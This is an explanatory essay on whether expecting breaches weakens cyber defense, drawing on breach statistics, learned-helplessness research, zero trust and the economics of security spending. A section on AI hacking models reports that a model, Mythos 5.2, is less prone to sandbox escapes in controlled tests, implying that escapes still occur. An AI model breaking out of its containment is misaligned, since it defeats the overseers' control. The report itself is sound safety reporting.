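# Does expecting to be breached weaken defense? Fatalism and the acceptance of risk in cybersecurity and AI companies

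## What "breaches are inevitable" means, and why AI has sharpened the question

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data from people who try to use, copy or damage them without permission. Many who work in it believe that no organization can keep attackers out forever, and they often say that a breach is a matter of "not if, but when". People who work on AI safety hear similar claims about failures of advanced AI systems. Some worry that this expectation breeds fatalism, the belief that harm will come whatever one does. Others think the expectation makes people prepare better.

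Defenders are the people and teams responsible for preventing, detecting or recovering from attacks or AI failures. An ordinary employee choosing a password is a user, not a defender. A breach happens when an attacker, or an AI system acting without permission, gets access it should not have. The Cybersecurity Framework from the US standards agency, NIST (2024), sorts defenders' work into six functions. Defenders govern by setting a strategy and deciding who is accountable for it. They identify the machines, data and suppliers at risk, and protect them with measures such as access controls and staff training. They detect signs of an intrusion, respond by containing it, and recover by restoring what it damaged.

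Half of that list would be pointless if protection always worked, so expecting some failure is part of the job. The dispute is over how that expectation affects the rest of the work.

### Three claims in one phrase

In March 2012, Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, used a well-known version of the phrase while urging companies to report attacks. He said there were "only two types of companies": those that hackers had already got into and those they would get into later (Associated Press, 2012). Fier, a director at the security company Darktrace, went further in *Even the most experienced cyber professionals agree* (2022), writing that defenders cannot stop determined attackers, that trying to keep them out of critical systems entirely is "futile", and that organizations should concentrate on limiting the damage. Fier also cited a survey in which 86% of security professionals agreed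 that breaches are inevitable.

It is hard to know what those professionals were agreeing to, because "inevitable" can mean that some breach will happen over many years, that defenders cannot stop a particular attack, or that an organization cannot avoid a catastrophic breach. People shift between these meanings without noticing, and the evidence for each is quite different.

Even a small yearly chance of a breach makes one almost certain over enough years. If the chance in any one year is *p*, and the years are independent of each other, the chance of at least one breach in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A company with a 5% chance each year has a 40% chance over ten years and a 64% chance over twenty. The table shows the same calculation for yearly chances of 2.5% and 9.3%, the second of which is a recent estimate for a typical company.

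| Yearly chance of a breach | At least one in 10 years | At least one in 20 years | At least one in 100 years | Average number of breached years in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 22% | 40% | 92% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% | 1.0 |
| 9.3% | 62% | 86% | over 99.9% | 1.9 |

Halving the yearly chance of a breach from 5% to 2.5% doubles the average wait for the first one, from 20 years to 40. Among 1,000 such companies, about 245 more would get through twenty years without a breach. Over a century, the chance of at least one breach falls only from 99% to 92%, so someone who looks only at whether a company is *ever* breached could miss that the extra protection prevented half the breaches. "At least once" is a bad measure of defensive work over long periods because it leaves out every breach after the first.

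The 9.3% comes from the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which used public records to model a typical company's chance of a significant incident in a given year. The estimate rose from 2.5% for 2008 to 9.3% for 2024. It is an average over very different companies, and if the same weak ones are breached repeatedly, the formula overstates how many companies will suffer at least one breach. The yearly chance more than doubled for companies with under $100 million in revenue but fell for those with more than $100 billion. Cyentia could not establish why, though it suggests larger security budgets as one possibility. If that is right, companies can lower their odds even though the overall trend is bad.

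*Learned helplessness is hurting the security industry*, an essay from the industry newsletter Venture in Security, disputes the common saying that attackers need to be right only once while defenders must be right every time. It argues that an intruder usually has to get past several barriers, and that each failed attempt gives defenders a chance to notice. Suppose an attack needs five steps and the intruder has an 80% chance of completing each one unnoticed (the numbers are invented). The attack succeeds about 33% of the time. If defenders cut the chance at each step to 70%, it succeeds about 17% of the time. Real barriers are less independent than this, since one stolen administrator's password may open all of them, and a patient attacker can come back. Still, defenders may be able to stop an intruder who has already got in.

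Defenders can rule out some attacks altogether. In Bishop Fox's *Cybersecurity Fatalism*, the security engineer Dan Petro gives the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text, such as a name. The attack no longer works when programmers use modern tools to keep commands and user input apart. At the other extreme, an attacker may exploit a flaw that the software's makers do not know about, so no fix exists yet. A defender may be unable to keep that attacker out, and can then only hope to detect the intrusion afterwards.

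The claim about catastrophe is the weakest of the three, because most breaches are small. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 38,000 paid cyber insurance claims in the United States. Of every 100 organizations with a paid claim, about 50 lost less than $83,000, ten lost more than $920,000, and two or three lost more than $5 million. If an organization has a 5% chance of a breach each year, and one breach in forty costs over $5 million, its chance of a breach that large over twenty years is about 2.5%, compared with 64% for a breach of any size. The 2.5% figure is rough, because the data omit claims too small for the insurer to pay and the recorded losses leave out uninsured harm. A $5 million loss that a bank would absorb could also put a small manufacturer out of business.

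The word "breach" can cover incidents that do little or no harm. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack within a year. About half of those had experienced only phishing, meaning fraudulent messages that try to trick the recipient. Just 19% of the affected businesses reported any negative outcome, and the median cost of the most disruptive incident was £0. The 43% figure is therefore weak evidence that disaster is coming.

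Large losses are concentrated in a few kinds of incident, which helps defenders decide what to prioritize. Cybersecurity Dive reported that among customers of the insurer Resilience, ransomware (software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays) made up under 6% of incidents in the first half of 2026 but about three quarters of losses. Regular backups help against ransomware, but they help less when an incident starts in a supplier's code, which the victim often has little control over. Software supply chain incidents were only 2% of the claims that Verizon examined, but the costliest 2.5% of them exceeded $100 million each.

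### What changed in 2026

This arithmetic treats the yearly chance of a breach as fixed, but in April 2026 many defenders had reason to think theirs was about to rise sharply. On April 7 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company did not plan to release widely because the model was so good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

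Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan to have the model used for defense first. The company gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic predicted that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no interest in using them safely. It also saw "reason for optimism", because the same abilities let defenders find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. A defender who noticed only the first prediction could easily take it as further proof that breaches are inevitable.

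Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two skills that the announcement had put side by side. Epoch's researchers saw a clear jump in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. They combined about fifteen tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

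Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws in the first place. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious published flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also brought in a lot of money for finding flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked data-transfer software whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were real and that, if they became widely available, defenders would have to repair software much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. Whether attacks rose that much would therefore depend partly on defenders.

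Tests of complete attacks left a similar gap in the evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But the institute could not tell whether the model could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the technology site Digit.

By November there was evidence from actual use. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large US technology firms that had Glasswing access with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. The number exploited did not change; the share fell because the firms were disclosing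 many more flaws that attackers never used. The extra disclosures therefore did not give attackers new openings, but it would be a stretch to say that attackers were doing worse.

Repair has gone far less well elsewhere. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a company that tracks software flaws, counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported and only 217 marked as fixed. Slow record-keeping may explain some of the missing repairs, but Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and recorded only 15 more fixes. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and a volunteer maintainer with a growing pile of reports has a better excuse than most for feeling that the effort is hopeless.

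No wave of insured losses had appeared by the middle of 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Resilience had not yet received a claim from an AI-related attack, although Resilience's report covers only the first half of the year.

AI also changed who counts as a defender. In November Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2. Kovacs (2026) writes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the company reported the model was better at finding flaws and less likely, in controlled tests, to break out of its sealed-off environment, which implies that some escapes still happen. For the staff of an AI company, the threat may come from their own product, and they too have to decide what to do about failures they expect.

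### Four predictions

Suppose attackers get better tools, a company's yearly chance of a breach doubles from 5% to 10%, and its defenders know it. Researchers and practitioners give four accounts of what happens next.

Expecting a breach could reduce the effort people put into preventing one. People who have repeatedly suffered harm they could not control may stop trying to prevent it, even once they can, which psychologists call learned helplessness. Venture in Security makes a similar argument about executives, who may reason that if a breach will happen regardless, they should spend only enough to comply with the rules.

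"Assume breach" is the rule that a system should be designed and monitored as if an attacker were already inside. Its supporters expect a company that follows it to shift effort to where it helps most, with more going into detection, backups and rehearsals and less into perimeter defenses that no longer keep attackers out. Michael Corn makes this argument in EDUCAUSE's *Hotline* (2025), an advice column for university security staff, in reply to a reader "exhausted by the trope" that a breach is a matter of when, not if. Corn recommends regular drills, as often as every couple of weeks within the security team.

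Research on organizational accidents emphasizes what follows each failure more than the threat itself. On this account, a company that survives a breach treats the lapse that allowed it as a little more acceptable. Standards slip gradually, and they slip faster as a growing threat brings more breaches to survive. Sociologists call this normalization of deviance. It can happen without budget cuts, so spending figures alone might not reveal it.

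The remaining account is risk compensation, in which people adjust their caution until the risk feels acceptable. Defenders facing a 10% chance would become more cautious until they felt comfortable, the opposite of what the helplessness account predicts. *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 84% of security and finance chiefs surveyed expected their budgets to grow. Growing budgets would fit risk compensation, but they would fit "assume breach" about as well. Their predictions differ when protection improves. If Glasswing's tools cut the company's risk back to 5%, risk compensation implies that its staff would start taking chances they had been avoiding, such as connecting more systems to the internet or putting off repairs.

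## The view that expecting breaches makes defenders give up

The argument that expecting breaches weakens defense begins with psychology experiments from the 1960s. Dogs that had received electric shocks they could not stop often sat through later shocks, even when escaping was easy. If defenders react the same way, a few breaches they could not have prevented might leave them passive even when better tools could help them prevent later ones.

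### The experiments on control

At the University of Pennsylvania, Bruce Overmier and Martin Seligman gave dogs shocks that the dogs could not stop, then moved them to a box where jumping a barrier would end the shock. The dogs typically failed to escape, but either the pain or the lack of control might have caused the failure. *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) separated these two possible causes with three groups of eight dogs.

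The dogs in one group hung in a harness and received 64 shocks over about an hour and a half. They could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads, and all eight learned to do so, though the experimenters had dropped two others that did not. A second group received shocks as long as the first group's average on each trial, but pressing the panel did nothing. These dogs typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. A third group received no shocks at this stage.

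A day later, every dog had ten trials at a new task. In each trial, the lights dimmed and a shock came through the floor ten seconds later. A dog could avoid or end the shock by jumping a shoulder-high barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to stop the shocks in the harness failed to escape on at least nine trials. Only one of the unshocked dogs did that badly, and none of the dogs that had been able to stop the shocks did. The two shocked groups had received the same amount of shock, so pain alone could not explain the difference between them.

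Some of the helpless dogs jumped the barrier once, which ended the shock, and then sat through the next one. If people behave like this, a defender who has given up might stop one attack and still not conclude that effort now works, and one who has stopped trying altogether would never find out. Five of the six worst-affected dogs still failed on every trial a week later. But Overmier and Seligman had found no effect when they waited 48 hours before first testing the dogs in the new box, so the effect was less durable than the one-week result suggests.

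Hiroto's *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness* (1974) reported a version of this experiment with 96 psychology students and a loud, unpleasant tone. A third of them could stop the tone with a button, a third had a button that did nothing, and the rest skipped this stage. All of them then used a new device that stopped the noise when they slid a knob to the correct side. The results resembled those in dogs.

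| Experience before the new task | Seligman and Maier: share of trials on which dogs failed to escape | Hiroto: share of trials on which students failed to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Could stop the shock or noise | 26% | 13% |
| Could not stop it | 73% | over 50% |
| None | 23% | 11% |

Hiroto's groups were less well matched than the groups of dogs. Students with a working button heard an average of 1.4 seconds of noise per trial, while those without one heard 5 seconds, although both groups rated the noise about equally unpleasant.

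A less famous part of Hiroto's experiment is more relevant to the dispute about "when, not if". Before the new task, Hiroto told half the students that stopping the noise depended on their own skill, and the other half that it was a guessing game. A red light came on five seconds before each noise, so a student who moved the knob in time could prevent it. Students who thought they were guessing prevented the noise on 3.2 of the 18 trials on average, compared with 6.1 for those who thought it was a matter of skill. But the guessing group was no more likely to leave the noise running once it had started. Having a useless button earlier made students much worse at stopping the noise but did not change how often they prevented it.

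Being told that the outcome was a matter of luck reduced prevention, while experiencing failure made the response worse. An experiment in which students slid a knob is too little to base a theory of cybersecurity on, but it suggests that a discouraging message and a discouraging experience can do different kinds of harm. People who complain about "when, not if" usually don't distinguish between the two.

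### How a high chance of failure can look like a lack of control

Seligman and Maier had a precise idea of what "control" meant. An animal has control if the chance of the shock ending is different when it acts from when it does not. If the two chances are equal for everything the animal might do, it has none. For a defender, control means that

P(breach | effort) < P(breach | no effort).

"When, not if" implies that both of these chances are high, but not that they are equal. Over a long enough period, though, they can look almost equal, because even halving the yearly chance of a breach barely changes the chance of ever having one. A defender who judges the effort by whether a breach ever happens could easily decide that it made no difference.

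This mistake is hard to correct because breaches are rare. The dogs could learn from 64 shocks in one session, but a company may go many years between breaches, so its security staff cannot tell from their own breaches whether their work helps. Without other feedback, such as how many intrusions they catch early, they will rely on whatever people in the industry keep repeating.

### How people explain their failures

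Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978) argued in *Learned Helplessness in Humans* that how people explain their failures determines how long helplessness lasts and how far it spreads. It should persist if they blame a lasting cause, and carry over into new situations if they blame a cause that affects many situations.

Suppose ransomware gets into a hospital through a server that nobody had updated. If the security team blames the missed update, it sees the cause as temporary and limited, and the theory predicts little lasting damage to the team's efforts. If the team decides that attackers always win, it sees the cause as permanent and as affecting everything it protects. The theory then predicts that the team will also put less effort into monitoring and backups, which had nothing to do with the missed update.

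Abramson and colleagues also distinguished personal helplessness, where people think others could have succeeded, from universal helplessness, where they think nobody could. They expected both to reduce effort, but only the personal kind to damage self-esteem. The slogan "when, not if" encourages the universal kind, so a defender could repeat it without embarrassment, and even find it comforting, while putting in less effort.

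This is probably the best theoretical argument that the slogan does harm, but the evidence for it is mixed. In a 1976 experiment reported in *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, depressed people did much better on later puzzles when they blamed their earlier failures on hard problems rather than their own incompetence. The researchers concluded that failure harmed performance when it lowered people's belief in their own ability. If so, telling a team that nobody could have stopped a particular attack might help it recover. But Abramson and colleagues cited a 1977 experiment in which both kinds of helplessness reduced effort.

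The remedy also depends on why people give up. Abramson and colleagues quote the psychologist Albert Bandura's point that people who doubt their abilities need to build them, while people whose abilities get no results need their surroundings to change. Another training course would do little for a security engineer who knows how to repair a server but whose managers will not let anyone take it offline.

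### The theory that "got it backward"

Half a century after their dog experiments, Maier and Seligman (2016) wrote in *Learned helplessness at fifty* that their 1967 theory "got it backward". They had believed that animals began by trying to escape and learned that trying was useless. They now think that passivity is the unlearned reaction to long exposure to something painful, and that animals have to learn that they have control.

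The evidence comes mostly from rats. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes experiments in which some rats could end shocks to their tails by turning a wheel, while others received identical shocks that they could not stop. Long shocks strongly activate cells in the brainstem that produce passivity and fear. In male rats that can stop the shocks, part of the front of the brain detects this control and quiets those cells. When researchers switched off that part, the rats still learned to turn the wheel but afterwards became as passive as rats without control. When researchers activated it in rats that could not stop the shocks, those rats later escaped normally.

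The revised theory also explains why the effect of uncontrollable shock wears off within two or three days, which is about how long the brainstem cells stay oversensitive. If passivity came from a learned belief that effort is useless, there would be no obvious reason for the belief to fade so quickly.

Under the old theory, an animal gave up because it expected its efforts to fail, much like someone who believes that breaches are inevitable, but the new theory requires no such expectation. The animal experiments are therefore poor evidence that expecting failure causes anyone to give up, which weakens the case that expecting breaches makes defenders do so. The experiments remain better evidence that long periods of uncontrolled harm can have that effect, at least for a while.

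Experience of control can also protect an animal later. Seligman and Maier found that dogs that first learned to escape in the box did not become helpless after shocks they could not stop. Baratta and colleagues describe a rat experiment in which control in adolescence still protected the animals 56 days later, in adulthood. Many defenders have spent years stopping attacks, so they may be harder to discourage than an animal with no history of success. Catching an intrusion themselves probably gives them more experience of control than having an email filter automatically block thousands of fraudulent messages.

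Helplessness could also be treated after it had developed. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) repeatedly forced helpless dogs to make the movement that ended the shock, and the dogs began to escape. The nearest equivalent for a security team might be a drill in which it has to contain an attack and succeeds. But having control protected male rats and not females, which learned to turn the wheel just as well but seemed to do it out of habit. This difference makes the rat findings a shaky basis for predictions about security teams.

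### Helplessness in organizations

Most defenders work for organizations, which can make their effort pointless in ways that have little to do with attackers. In *Learned Helplessness*, Martinko and Gardner (1982) proposed that organizations often unintentionally train their employees to fail, and that the resulting passivity frequently continues after a change makes success possible.

For example, a security analyst might report the same unprotected database every quarter, then stop after the third or fourth report because the team that owns it always has something more urgent to do. The company then hires a new security chief who has the authority to order repairs. If Martinko and Gardner are right, the analyst may still not mention the database. This could happen even if the attackers hadn't changed and nobody believed that breaches were inevitable.

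Martinko and Gardner offered a theory but did not test it. Campbell and Martinko (1998), in *An Integrative Attributional Perspective of Empowerment and Learned Helplessness*, later used interviews, questionnaires and observation to compare employees who felt empowered with employees who seemed helpless. The two groups differed reliably in how they explained events, what they expected and how they behaved. This makes it more plausible that helplessness exists at work, but the comparison cannot show whether uncontrollable failures made some employees passive or whether passive employees failed more often and explained their failures differently.

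### What studies of security have found

The best-known study of resignation in cybersecurity is a 2016 study by Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency. They interviewed 40 computer users about their online activities and their views of security. CyberScoop's *NIST study warns on cyber ‘security fatigue’* explains that every participant answered the same open-ended questions, and that the researchers analyzed the language of the answers instead of only counting them. None of the questions was about fatigue, but more than half of the participants described feeling overwhelmed and tired of being constantly on alert. The researchers linked this weariness to "resignation, loss of control, fatalism, risk minimization, and decision avoidance".

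The study is stronger because so many people raised the subject unprompted. But we can't tell from 40 interviews how common the feeling is among Americans generally, and the interviews recorded only what people said about their behavior. The study also had no comparison group that faced fewer security demands.

The participants were careless for different reasons. According to NIST's *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly*, some asked how they could protect their data when large organizations were often hacked, which is close to the fatalism that critics of "when, not if" worry about. Many others had the opposite belief about their risk, thinking they were too unimportant for anyone to attack, and this also gave them a reason not to bother. Still others left security to their bank or online store. Much of the weariness came from workload. Theofanos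 noted that people who once had a single work password now had to remember 25 or 30. The researchers advised giving users fewer and simpler decisions, which would help regardless of what users believed about breaches.

NIST's 2016 findings are about ordinary users, for whom security is a chore they do to get to other tasks. Defenders, by contrast, have training and tools and are paid to care about security. NIST said its researchers would interview cybersecurity professionals next.

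Other work on helplessness has the same limitation. Bada and Nurse (2019), in *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, reviewed research on the public's reactions and wrote that victims may feel helpless, and that people who see a serious threat but doubt they can prevent it may deny the danger. They rely partly on research into frightening public-safety messages, which is closer to a direct test of fatalism. But they also note that few victims of fraud and computer misuse suffer it more than once, which they take as a sign that people learn from the experience. I would not rely on that finding either way, because most victims of a fairly uncommon crime would avoid a second one by chance.

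Resignation does not always stop people from wanting to do better. In *Confident yet Concerned*, Adama, Biddle and colleagues (2026) surveyed 236 computing students in Auckland. The researchers wondered whether something like "digital resignation", the conviction that online surveillance is inescapable, also affected security. The students fell into two groups of nearly equal size. Those who felt less prepared and less confident wanted to learn more, while the confident students were less enthusiastic. If helplessness simply made people give up, we would expect the reverse, although students who want to learn more may still not protect themselves any better.

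Research on professionals has concentrated on burnout, which people often treat as the same thing as giving up. *A Roadmap to Address Burnout in the Cybersecurity Profession* (Rangarajan, Nobles and colleagues, 2025) describes burnout as a response to long-term stress at work that involves emotional exhaustion, cynicism and less belief in one's own effectiveness. This loss of belief overlaps with helplessness, but people can burn out because they try too hard for too long, which seems to be what happened in the paper's central study.

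In 2023, researchers interviewed ten former cyber operators from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Long hours, traumatic material and constant stress had worn many of them down, and six mentioned effects on their sleep. Yet eight spoke enthusiastically about the mission, and several said at first that they would go back, then added that their spouses would never allow it. They did not think their work was pointless. But they may not have been defenders, since NSA operators also carry out intelligence work, so we can learn little from their experience about how a company's security team reacts to repeated breaches.

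### What practitioners say about the slogan

Security practitioners make this accusation most directly. Venture in Security argues that "when, not if" normalizes defeat, and that teams that absorb this attitude become less creative and less willing to invest in prevention. It finds the same attitude in the saying that people are "the weakest link". That saying could lead a company to design systems that survive an employee's mistake, but Venture in Security argues that it more often becomes the excuse that some employee will click on a bad link whatever the security team does.

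The essay contains no data on budgets or effort, and its author concedes that the people who repeat these phrases mean well and that preparing for a breach is sensible. The argument that executives might pay only for compliance if a breach is certain describes a calculation, which economists call rational fatalism, rather than helplessness. Better figures on what security spending achieves might change that calculation, but figures alone would do less for an analyst whose warnings nobody has acted on for years.

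Dan Petro of Bishop Fox describes how fatalism might look inside a company. Managers ask why they should repair a critical flaw when another will turn up next month. They leave the faulty code in a web application and put a filter in front of it, or leave servers unrepaired and install a system to watch for intruders. Petro says this happens far more often than people think, but gives no numbers. These managers are still trying to protect their systems, and may be spending a good deal of money. Their mistake is to accept a problem they could remove, which would not show up as a fall in the security budget.

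### The test that would settle it

The view depends on whether defenders who have faced attacks they could not stop try less hard once they can stop them. Researchers could test this by adapting the dog experiment to a cyber range, a simulated network where security teams train. One group would face attacks it could contain. A second would face the same attacks for the same length of time but could do nothing to affect them. A third would face no attacks at this stage. All three groups would then defend a new network against an attack they could stop, while researchers recorded how soon they acted, how many warnings they investigated and whether they gave up.

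The researchers could tell half of each group beforehand that breaches are inevitable, to separate the effect of that message from the effect of the experience. Hiroto's results suggest measuring prevention and response separately, since the message might reduce one without affecting the other. Testing people again a week later would show whether the effect lasts.

None of the studies above ran this test on security staff, but real breaches could provide a rougher version. When attackers exploit an unknown flaw in one supplier's product, researchers could compare the security teams of that supplier's customers with similar teams that happened to use a different supplier, and see which repaired later flaws faster. But a breach also tends to frighten executives into approving money and staff, so a discouraged team might still repair flaws faster than before.

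## The view that expecting breaches puts defensive effort where it helps most

Supporters of "assume breach" take the expectation that breaches will happen as a guide to designing systems. Companies can use an economic model from 2002 to work out how much they should still spend on keeping attackers out. Under that model, a company in greater danger should sometimes spend more on prevention and sometimes nothing, depending on how much protection the next dollar buys.

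### From guarding the edge to zero trust

Companies used to put most of their defenses at the edge of their networks. A firewall screened traffic from the internet, but an attacker who got past it could often move around inside with little difficulty. The NIST guide *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) traces the reaction against this design to US military work and to the Jericho Forum, an industry group that in 2004 publicized the limits of relying on a single barrier around a large network.

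An early version of the phrase "assume breach" appears in *Assuming the breach* (2008), a blog about doing security when "the barbarians are already past the gate and in the courtyard". Its author admitted not having written up most of the idea yet.

By December 2010 the US National Security Agency was working on the same assumption. Debora Plunkett, who ran the directorate that protects national security networks, said the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", Fox News reported. The agency responded with standardized systems, constant auditing and sensors, according to Help Net Security's *NSA considers its networks compromised*.

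Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said more bluntly in 2012 that "if somebody wants to get in, they're getting in". O'Reilly's *Assume breach* treats this remark as the core of the approach, but also gives a more practical reason for it: trying to keep attackers out does not by itself push a company to keep testing its defenses.

John Kindervag, then at the research company Forrester, coined the name "zero trust" for a design with rules based on this assumption. Rose and colleagues explain it by comparison with an airport, where passengers go through security once and everyone in the boarding area then counts as trusted. Zero trust makes the trusted area as small as possible by moving the checks closer to whatever needs protecting. Software called a policy engine grants or refuses each request for access based on information such as who is asking, what device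 they are using, and whether the behavior is unusual. Permission to open one file or program does not carry over to another.

Suppose an attacker steals the password of an accountant at a hospital. On an old-fashioned network, that might be enough to reach the patient records, because the request comes from inside. Under zero trust, the accountant's login opens only the systems that accountants need. The hospital has also divided its network into segments, so a computer in accounting cannot connect to the medical equipment. When the attacker tries to open the patient records at three in the morning from an unfamiliar laptop, the system blocks the attempt and alerts the security team.

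NIST and 24 collaborators have since worked on 19 example zero trust systems using commercial products. The examples show that organizations can build zero trust, but they don't measure how many breaches it prevents. The design also creates a new target, the policy engine. SecurityWeek explains that anyone who subverts it, whether an attacker with the right credentials or a careless employee, could do serious damage.

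Companies need to assume that attackers may reach their recovery systems, just as they assume that attackers may get into their networks. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident investigators, describes ransomware groups that find and delete backups and take over the systems that manage employees' logins, so that victims must pay or rebuild. Mandiant advises companies to keep a separate recovery environment and unalterable copies of critical systems. A company that has never rehearsed a recovery may discover during an attack that it needs its ordinary login system to reach its backups.

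### Why faster detection proves little

If "assume breach" works, defenders should be finding intruders sooner. Mandiant publishes the median "dwell time", the number of days between a break-in and its discovery, for the cases it investigates. The figures below come from its 2026 report and, for earlier editions, from accounts in SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor*, Google Cloud (2022) and the website Fixed Intel.

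| Year | Median days before discovery |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 |
| 2015 | 146 |
| 2019 | 56 |
| 2020 | 24 |
| 2021 | 21 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 |

Attackers, rather than better defense, caused part of the fall from over a year to two weeks. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, so its victims learn about the break-in quickly even if they are bad at detecting intrusions. In 2020 the median was 5 days for ransomware and 45 days for everything else, and ransomware's share of Mandiant's cases had risen from 14% to 25% in a year. The regional figures reported by SecurityWeek fit this explanation. In the Americas, where ransomware made up more than 27% of cases, the median fell from 60 days to 17. In Asia and the Pacific, where ransomware cases became less common, it rose from 54 days to 76.

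Ransomware gangs also sped up. Sophos' *Active Adversary Report for Security Practitioners* (2023) found that the median dwell time in ransomware attacks, the time from intrusion to detection, had fallen 44% in a year to five days. It concluded that attackers were hurrying partly because they knew detection had improved. Defenders deserve some credit for that, but a shorter attack does little for the victim if the attacker still finishes it.

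The slight rise since 2023 is equally poor evidence that defenders are getting worse. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8% a year earlier, and they try to stay hidden. The median stay in espionage cases was 122 days. Intruders using one hidden access tool, BRICKSTORM, stayed for an average of 393 days, while companies typically keep activity logs for only 90 days.

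Who first noticed the breach is more informative. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases in 2025, up from 43% in 2024, and presents this as progress. But the share was 47% in 2019 and 59% in 2020, so there is no clear trend. In 44% of the 2025 ransomware cases, victims first learned of the breach from the attackers.

These figures come only from cases that Mandiant investigated, so they leave out intrusions that nobody discovered. They also combine companies that assume breach with companies that do not, so they cannot show whether assuming breach helps.

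### How much prevention is worth buying

Monitoring and recovery use money that could have gone to prevention. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much prevention is worth buying for a particular set of information, such as a customer list. Suppose an attack is certain to come. With the firm's existing defenses it will succeed with probability *v*, and a breach would cost *L*. If the firm spends a further *z* on security, the probability falls to *S*(*z*, *v*). The firm should choose *z* to make this as large as possible:

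[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

The first part is the expected loss that the spending prevents, and the second is the amount spent. The firm should keep spending until the next dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each dollar buys less protection than the one before, and tried two formulas for *S* that fit this assumption.

The first formula is *S* = *v*^(*az* + 1), where *v* is the chance of a breach before a firm spends *z* on security, *S* is the chance afterward, and *a* measures how effective the spending is. Suppose a breach would cost $10 million, *z* is in millions of dollars, and *a* is 1. A firm with a 50% chance of a breach can cut it to 25% by spending $1 million, which reduces its expected loss by $2.5 million. For a firm with a 90% chance, the same spending cuts it only to 81%. That reduces the expected loss by $900,000, which is $100,000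 less than the firm spent.

The firm should spend until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss, which happens when *v*^(*az* + 1) = 1/(−*aL* ln *v*). At *v* = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.144, so the firm should spend about $1.8 million, which lowers its chance of a breach to about 14.4%. At *v* = 0.8, it should spend about $2.6 million. At *v* = 0.9, it should spend nothing, because the first dollar prevents only 95 cents of expected loss.

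Under the second formula, *S* = *v*/(*az* + 1)^*b*, a given amount of spending cuts the chance of a breach by the same proportion, however high that chance was to begin with. With *b* = 1 and the same value of *a*, the first million spent halves the chance of a breach whether it starts at 50% or 90%.

| Chance of a breach without more spending | First formula: best spending | Chance that remains | Second formula: best spending | Chance that remains |
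|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.8 million | 14% | $1.2 million | 22% |
| 80% | $2.6 million | 45% | $1.8 million | 28% |
| 90% | nothing | 90% | $2.0 million | 30% |

Two firms could therefore agree that a breach is 90% likely, yet one could be right to keep spending on defense and the other to give up. Giving up is sound only if more spending would no longer buy much protection, and a firm can't learn whether that is so from the phrase "when, not if". Gordon and Loeb's example of a hopeless case is a plan to sell part of a business, which so many people know about that it may leak however closely the firm watches its staff.

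A firm that stops spending at 90% is practicing rational fatalism, a pattern researchers have also studied in health behavior. The calculation covers only one set of information, and the firm may be able to use the money better on something less exposed. From outside, though, it may look just like a firm whose staff have given up.

It also covers only spending that makes a breach less likely. Suppose the firm at 90% could pay $1 million for isolated backups that halve the cost of a breach. Its expected loss would fall from $9 million to $4.5 million, a gain of $3.5 million after paying for the backups. The strongest argument for "assume breach" is that a firm that can do little to prevent a breach may still be able to make it much less expensive.

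### The 37% rule and its critics

Gordon and Loeb also proved that, under both formulas, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would otherwise expect. In the example above, the firm with a 50% chance expects to lose $5 million and should spend 36% of that. The best amount is often much lower, and under the second formula with *b* = 1, it never exceeds 25% of the expected loss.

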